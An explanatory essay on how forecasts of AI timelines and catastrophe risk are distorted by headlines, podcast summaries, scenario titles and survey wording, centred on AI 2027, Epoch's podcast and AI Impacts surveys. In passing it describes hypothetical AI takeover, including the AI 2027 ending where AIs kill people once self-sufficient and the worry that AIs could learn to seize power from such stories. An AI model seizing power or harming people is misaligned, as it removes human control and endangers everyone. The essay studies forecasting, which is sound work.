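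The alarming language in Patel's title came from Christiano. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was urgent to find out whether such AI was three, six or 12 months away. In that passage, Christiano was mainly arguing that people should investigate the question. The title includes only the longest of his three periods and omits the call to investigate.

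Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The first statement gives only a rough order of magnitude. Someone who thought the risk was 5% could have said the same thing, since the midpoint between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale is about 3%. Retelling a forecast can make it sound milder as well as more dramatic. Mowshowitz paraphrased the second statement as the slightly weaker "more than 10%", although he quoted Christiano's words underneath.

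### What a longer conversation can add

In 2025, Epoch AI published a four-hour discussion between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked there at the time. Erdil had some of the latest timelines in the organisation and Barnett some of the earliest. They gave separate dates for separate events. Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would stay above 5% a year for a couple of years was about 35 years away. He guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20 years, and Barnett corrected this to 10 to 15.

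Barnett's median forecast was that growth would reach 30% a year in about 20 years or slightly more, although he thought AI capable of producing such growth was only 10 to 15 years away. He explained that even if AI could match people at everything, he would be only 70–80% sure that growth would reach 30%.

These figures are consistent with each other. If growth has a 75% chance of following the AI, the chance of both reaches 50% only when the chance of the AI reaches 67%. If the AI has a median arrival time of 12.5 years and the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, that takes about 20 years. Someone who quoted only "Barnett's timeline" would have to choose between two dates that he had good reasons for giving, and would leave out why they differ.

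Erdil also admitted some mistakes. In 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 he thought this would happen in 2028 or 2029. He had also been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. Barnett asked whether someone whose forecast dates kept moving earlier should "update all the way" to much earlier ones. Erdil answered that he had not revised his forecast often enough to show a bias.

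Most people will not listen to Epoch's four-hour podcast on AI timelines. A language model wrote *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, and the person who posted it had not heard the discussion. The summary puts the arguments under headings such as "Barnett's Position (Fewer Major Bottlenecks)". It keeps some of the speakers' hedges, but the headings make two people thinking aloud look more like members of opposing camps.

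Lists of forecasts leave out even more. Journalists often collect people's "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk and 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It gives 10–25% for Amodei, but his figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", which doesn't have to mean extinction. The list gives no deadlines. Axios also quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", but a reader who sees only the list might think he had calculated his range.

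Some forecasters do not have such a number ready. A reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked how the probability of doom had changed. One author replied that he did not track it closely, but that bad political news and good technical news had roughly cancelled out. His answer is more informative than a percentage, but it can't be included in a list of percentages.

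### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues made their scenario, *AI 2027*, easier to misread by putting a year in the title, especially since 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode (the year he thought most likely) and not his median. They chose the title with the help of a survey, though one of them had argued for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which would have given headline writers no date to repeat.

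In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group had tried to make its scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They did not always choose the most likely next event, because that would have made the story too uneventful. He gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely version of any one month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. Lifland thought the group should perhaps have included more surprises, though each would have given critics another unlikely detail to attack.

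The group also wrote two endings, one in which humanity dies and one in which it survives. According to Lifland, one reason was that readers of a single ending might have overestimated the group's confidence. But most people who mention the scenario use its title, which doesn't show that there are two endings.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* observed that nobody associated with the AI 2027 project, except perhaps the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in its story. Someone who was evidently Jurkovic replied that he did not expect this either, and that his median forecast for AGI was the second half of 2028.

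The press often treated the story as a prediction. In May 2025, the New York Times published Ross Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo under the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A copy on a university website has both that heading and the title *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the scenario "predicted" a superintelligence that would destroy humanity, and the article's opening summary didn't mention the other ending.

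The authors themselves called *AI 2027* a forecast, as did 80,000 Hours in a friendly interview with Kokotajlo, so journalists did not invent the description. The error was to treat one possible course of events as what the authors thought would happen, and to date all of it to 2027. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that people sometimes thought his group was more confident than it was, but that most seemed not to make this mistake.

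### The headlines of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the group released a new model of AI timelines, and in January several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the end of the world to a later date. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised that an expert would reveal "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end.

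The business magazine Inc went furthest, with the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the story, as Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Lifland explained on AXRP that the AIs in the bad ending wait until 2030 to kill people, to be sure they can survive on their own first. The headline therefore gets the story's date wrong, and it leaves out the other ending and the authors' uncertainty.

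The group replied on 27 January, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied otherwise. It also complained that four newspapers had attributed the date on its model's website to Kokotajlo, when the website was using the settings of Lifland, who expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo. This mistake was separate from the confusion between modes and medians.

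We can use the medians in the group's reply to work out how much these mistakes could matter. In the table, we treat a year given alone as the middle of that year, as the group does.

| Comparison of dates for AGI | Apparent delay |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 (2028) with his median in January 2026 (December 2030) | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median in April 2025 (2031) with his median in January 2026 (January 2035) | 3.5 years |
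| The year in the story (2027) with Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 | 3.5 years |
| The year in the story (2027) with Lifland's median in January 2026 | 7.5 years |

Both forecasters had moved their dates later, so "delays timeline" was correct. But comparing the story's date with Lifland's new median would make Kokotajlo's revision look three times as large as it was.

The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings and wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors. A commenter under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* recommended writing directly to the journalists and their editors.

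The headlines about a delay also left out most of the history of Kokotajlo's forecasts. From his public statements, the group estimated that his median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The move to late 2030 reversed only a small part of that change. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April, it added the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

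### Whether a scenario helps to cause what it describes

Saffron Huang, who studies the social effects of AI at Anthropic, objected to *AI 2027* for a different reason. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that forecasts affect what people do, so forecasters cannot simply observe the future. She gives the example of venture capital, where investors may fund a technology because everyone expects it to win, and the money then helps it win.

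Huang thought *AI 2027* made its events seem inevitable. It presented a smooth story backed by its authors' forecasting credentials, but gave readers little idea of where people could intervene. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it discouraging. Huang also thought it unfair to focus readers on one path and then say the uncertainty was very large.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that its writers were "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the story would not come true. This answers the accusation that they wanted a race between the United States and China. Huang's objection does not depend on what they wanted, since a story can encourage a race even if its writers hope to prevent one.

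Kokotajlo took this objection more seriously than most. He told jasmi.news that he worried AI companies would use the scenario to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety by pointing to China or less careful rivals. He mainly argued that the companies already wanted to go faster and would have found another excuse. He also thought the benefits were much larger than the harm, because people who understand the danger are more likely to avoid it. He compared staying silent to not mentioning that a bus is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver will hit the accelerator.

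He was less worried that future AIs might learn to seize power from stories like his. In his view, developers should remove such stories from the training data, but an AI that would seize power because of a story is not safe enough to use anyway.

Kokotajlo's defence assumes that the scenario affects the public much more than it affects the companies. This is plausible, because companies have strong commercial reasons to go faster, while many people have not formed a view. But he also told Huang that he doubted the group would have much influence. If that were true, the scenario would do little good or harm. Huang thought he underestimated his influence. She asked why the group had not waited to publish the scenario together with its policy recommendations. Kokotajlo thought the recommendations would make more sense once people had seen where AI was heading.

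The effect of a public forecast can be written as an equation. Suppose a dangerous race has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a probability *p*, alarmed governments act, and the chance falls to

60% − 0.3*p*

A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because publishing it lowers the chance to 42%. To be right, she has to publish about 46%, the number that is still correct after people react to it. If publicity encourages the race instead, raising the chance to 60% + 0.3*p*, where *p* is the published forecast, the correct number is about 86%. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can find such a number if their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar result that year.

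Nobody knows how strongly people react to AI forecasts, or even whether publicity makes a race more or less likely. Huang's interviewer pointed out that forecasts favouring Hillary Clinton in 2016 may have persuaded some of her supporters not to vote, although this is hard to prove. A forecast can therefore help prevent what it predicts, and Kokotajlo hopes his will. Neither he nor Huang offers measurements that would settle the matter.

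Kokotajlo wants to counter false certainty with more scenarios, so that readers can compare several possible futures. His group ran a contest to encourage people to write them, but received only about 15 entries, and he thought most were poor. He would especially like optimists to write detailed accounts of how AI could go well.

### The same survey question asked in different ways

Survey researchers can test the effect of wording more directly, by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has done this in several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences.

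One version of the survey asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asks when every occupation will be "fully automatable", meaning machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
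| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Its combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of every occupation being automatable by 2037.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Both versions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore how quickly people would adopt it, although the surveys' phrase for the second event, "full automation of labour", suggests that businesses must already have replaced their workers.

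The two versions differed in more than wording, because people who got the occupation version had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Those questions may have made them think of difficult cases that "every task" did not bring to mind. The survey cannot show which group was closer to the truth, but a newspaper could use it to report either 2047 or 2116 as the date when researchers expect machines to surpass human workers.

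AI Impacts also varied how it asked for probabilities. It asked some respondents how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others how likely the event was to happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers, but Sarma and colleagues reported that the answers from people given fixed periods implied dates ten to fifteen years later.

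Even small differences in early probabilities can have this effect. Suppose a researcher would answer "40 years" when asked how long it will take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task. If the yearly chance of success is constant, her answer implies a 16% chance within 10 years and 29% within 20. When asked about those periods instead, she may choose round numbers and answer 10% and 20%. Under the same assumption, those answers imply a median of more than 60 years. Each probability is less than ten percentage points lower, but the median is more than twenty years later.

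AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers, then averages the curves from both versions of the question to avoid choosing one version over the other. But the published date also depends on how many people received each version, and it may not match what any respondent believes.

Questions about risk have a similar problem. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the samples were small enough for chance to matter, but the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the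 catastrophe easier to imagine.

Comparing answers to the same question over time can still show whether opinion is changing. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Both versions suggest that researchers had come to expect faster progress in AI, but they give very different estimates of how much expectations had shifted.

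### Whether people's beliefs change as well

None of the survey experiments shows that a question changed what someone already believed. Respondents may have had a settled view and expressed it inconsistently, or they may never have thought about a date until they took the survey. The results would be the same in either case.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs stayed the same in the interview and newspaper cases. Kokotajlo immediately rejected Patel's description of his view, and his group answered the January headlines by publishing the medians it had held before and after its revision. Experiments on commitment suggest that defending a public position can affect how people think, but nobody measured Kokotajlo's beliefs before and after his interviews.

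Private conversations may have more influence. In the history that accompanies *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland writes that his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He could not remember exactly why, but thought it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Three years earlier, he had discounted such people's views because he thought the field attracted those who expected AI soon. In August 2025, Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2029 the day after discussing timelines with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. GPT-5 had also come out that month, so the conversation may not explain his estimate.

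Writing a scenario may also change what its writers believe. Lifland told AXRP that his group had tried to write a happy ending in which people gained enough time to make AI safe without relying on luck. The group struggled to find political events that would make this realistic, and took that difficulty as evidence that a good outcome would be hard to achieve. The difficulty may partly reflect the limits of what a few writers could imagine.

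Researchers could test whether interviews change beliefs by asking forecasters for full probability distributions, then interviewing a randomly chosen half of them. They would ask everyone the same questions again the next day and a month later. If the interviewed forecasters' answers shifted the next day but returned to the original ones within a month, the interview probably changed only what they were willing to say. If the shift lasted, the interview probably changed what they believed.
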